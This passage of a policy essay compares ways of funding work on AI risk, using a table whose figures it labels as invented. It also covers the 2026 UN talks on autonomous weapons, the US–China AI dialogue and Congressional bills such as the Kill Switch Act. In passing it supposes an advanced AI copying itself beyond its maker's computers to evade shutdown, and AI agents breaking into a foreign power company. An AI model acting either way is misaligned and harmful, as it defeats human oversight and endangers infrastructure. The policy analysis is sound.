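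Founders Pledge argues that the strategic risks of military AI get too little money. It says the largest organisations in the field concentrate on humanitarian questions, and the few people who study automation bias or nuclear stability receive even less funding than those organisations do. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite complaint above, because studies that simulate presidents can be well funded while little money goes to finding out whether intelligence officers check what a chatbot tells them. The Founders Pledge summary may be out of date, since it describes the spread of autonomous weapons as likely in the near future.

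Singer criticises the simulations a little too harshly, because any government planning to use a model should know how sharply a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

He also says the wider study of existential risk from AI receives "multiple billions of dollars" at leading universities. He doesn't say over what period, or how much of this is ordinary computer science. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, work on superintelligence is far better funded than work on the strategic risks of military AI. But the two fields don't always compete for money. The Future of Life Institute, best known for wanting to pause advanced AI, paid for *Converging Risks* and for the workshops behind it, where more than 300 people discussed subjects including nuclear risk and military AI.

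### How to spend $10 million

Donors often compare causes by *scale* (how much harm a problem could do), *neglectedness* (how little others spend on it) and *tractability* (how much of the problem extra effort would remove). A foundation with $10 million can use these criteria to choose between alignment research, safer military decision-making and work towards agreements between the United States and China.

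The table uses the invented risks from the earlier comparison of death tolls, including the extra takeover risk from military rivalry. The spending and tractability figures are also invented. The calculation assumes that every doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of the risk.

| | Alignment research | Safer military decisions | US–China agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk it addresses | 0.35% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
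| Expected deaths it addresses | 35 million | 40 million | 50 million |
| Current spending | $500 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Share of risk removed by doubling the budget | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Share removed by an extra $10 million | 0.14% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Reduction in existential risk | 5 in a million | 10 in a million | 14 in a million |
| Expected deaths prevented | 50,000 | 2 million | 585,000 |

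Alignment research addresses more than 17 times as much existential risk as work on safer military decisions, but a $10 million grant reduces existential risk twice as much if it goes to the military work. The grant would double funding for that work but add only 2% to funding for alignment. A donor can therefore believe that superintelligence is a much greater threat to humanity's survival and still fund work on military AI.

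However, the estimate that the military grant would prevent deaths for $5 each looks too good, since even very effective charities spend far more. The most likely mistake is the 5% in the fourth row. Armies keep their systems secret and don't have to listen to outside researchers, so doubling a small research budget might achieve very little. If the grant removed only 1% of the risk, it would reduce existential risk by 2 in a million, less than alignment research would. But it would still prevent 400,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as alignment research.

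In the table, agreements rank first for reducing existential risk, but only if private money can influence governments. If doubling the budget removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 2%, they would rank below alignment research here too. There is some precedent for private money having this influence. American and Soviet scientists began meeting at the privately funded Pugwash conferences in 1957, and their discussions helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

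Founders Pledge advises donors to concentrate on the countries most likely to use autonomous systems, possibly starting with talks between two of them, rather than trying to include every country. It also warns of a shortage of specialists, so a field this small couldn't spend $10 million well in a year. Over five years, the money would pay for about ten people at $200,000 a year each. Some could organise unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, and others could measure how often analysts make mistakes with and without AI. That seems a better use of the money than increasing alignment research funding by 2%, unless the donor knows of an unusually promising alignment project that nobody else will fund.

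### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The November talks on autonomous weapons were a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Their opposition was enough to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

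The delegates instead told a group of government experts to draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that most governments would go further, though JURIST reports that some of the 98 are only open to negotiating.

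Those governments could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and one without them would do little to prevent a global catastrophe. Even a treaty that included them would address only part of the military route. It would probably not have applied to the false report about the Chinese ship, and it would not regulate AI laboratories.

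### Talks between the United States and China

Talks between Washington and Beijing could affect both routes. US and Chinese officials resumed discussions about AI in May 2026. In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

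The White House misleadingly calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name doesn't mean that either government has accepted the argument about systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the two sides agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry still says "AI".

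The planned agenda for the US-China talks is more informative. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the countries intend to share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. The checks bear mostly on the superintelligence route, while human authority bears on both routes. China's public summary listed neither topic.

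The incident channel could be the most useful part. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and an early warning could prevent retaliation. But the governments haven't said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what happens after a warning. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical fault could still look like an attack. A government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about, so the channel will work much better if the law requires companies to report such incidents to their own governments within hours.

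Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

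That is broader than the earlier understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear launches. It is also easy to satisfy, since humans took part in both the decision to board the Chinese ship and the strike on the school in Minab. A useful agreement would have to specify what the humans must check and how much time they need to do it.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new limits among the threats to the two countries' truce. The limits might delay a Chinese superintelligence and weaken Chinese military AI. But unlike limits that both countries accept, they leave American companies free to continue and give China a reason to believe that the United States is trying to win.

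### Bills in Congress

Congress has paid more attention to the superintelligence route. The shutdown mechanisms in the Kill Switch Act would help most with a system that still runs on its maker's computers, and much less with one that has copied itself elsewhere. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI goes further. Because it would include China, it could also ease the rivalry between the United States and China if both agreed to inspections. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal programme that tests for dangers including loss of control. Firms that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

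US law already calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, but Kimball thinks legislation isn't keeping up with how armies use AI. A modest bill could require every intelligence report to state which parts AI produced, and a second analyst to check those parts against the original sources before anyone acts on them. The bill wouldn't depend on an agreement with China or a forecast about superintelligence, and under it the officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship would have known which parts of their report came from AI.
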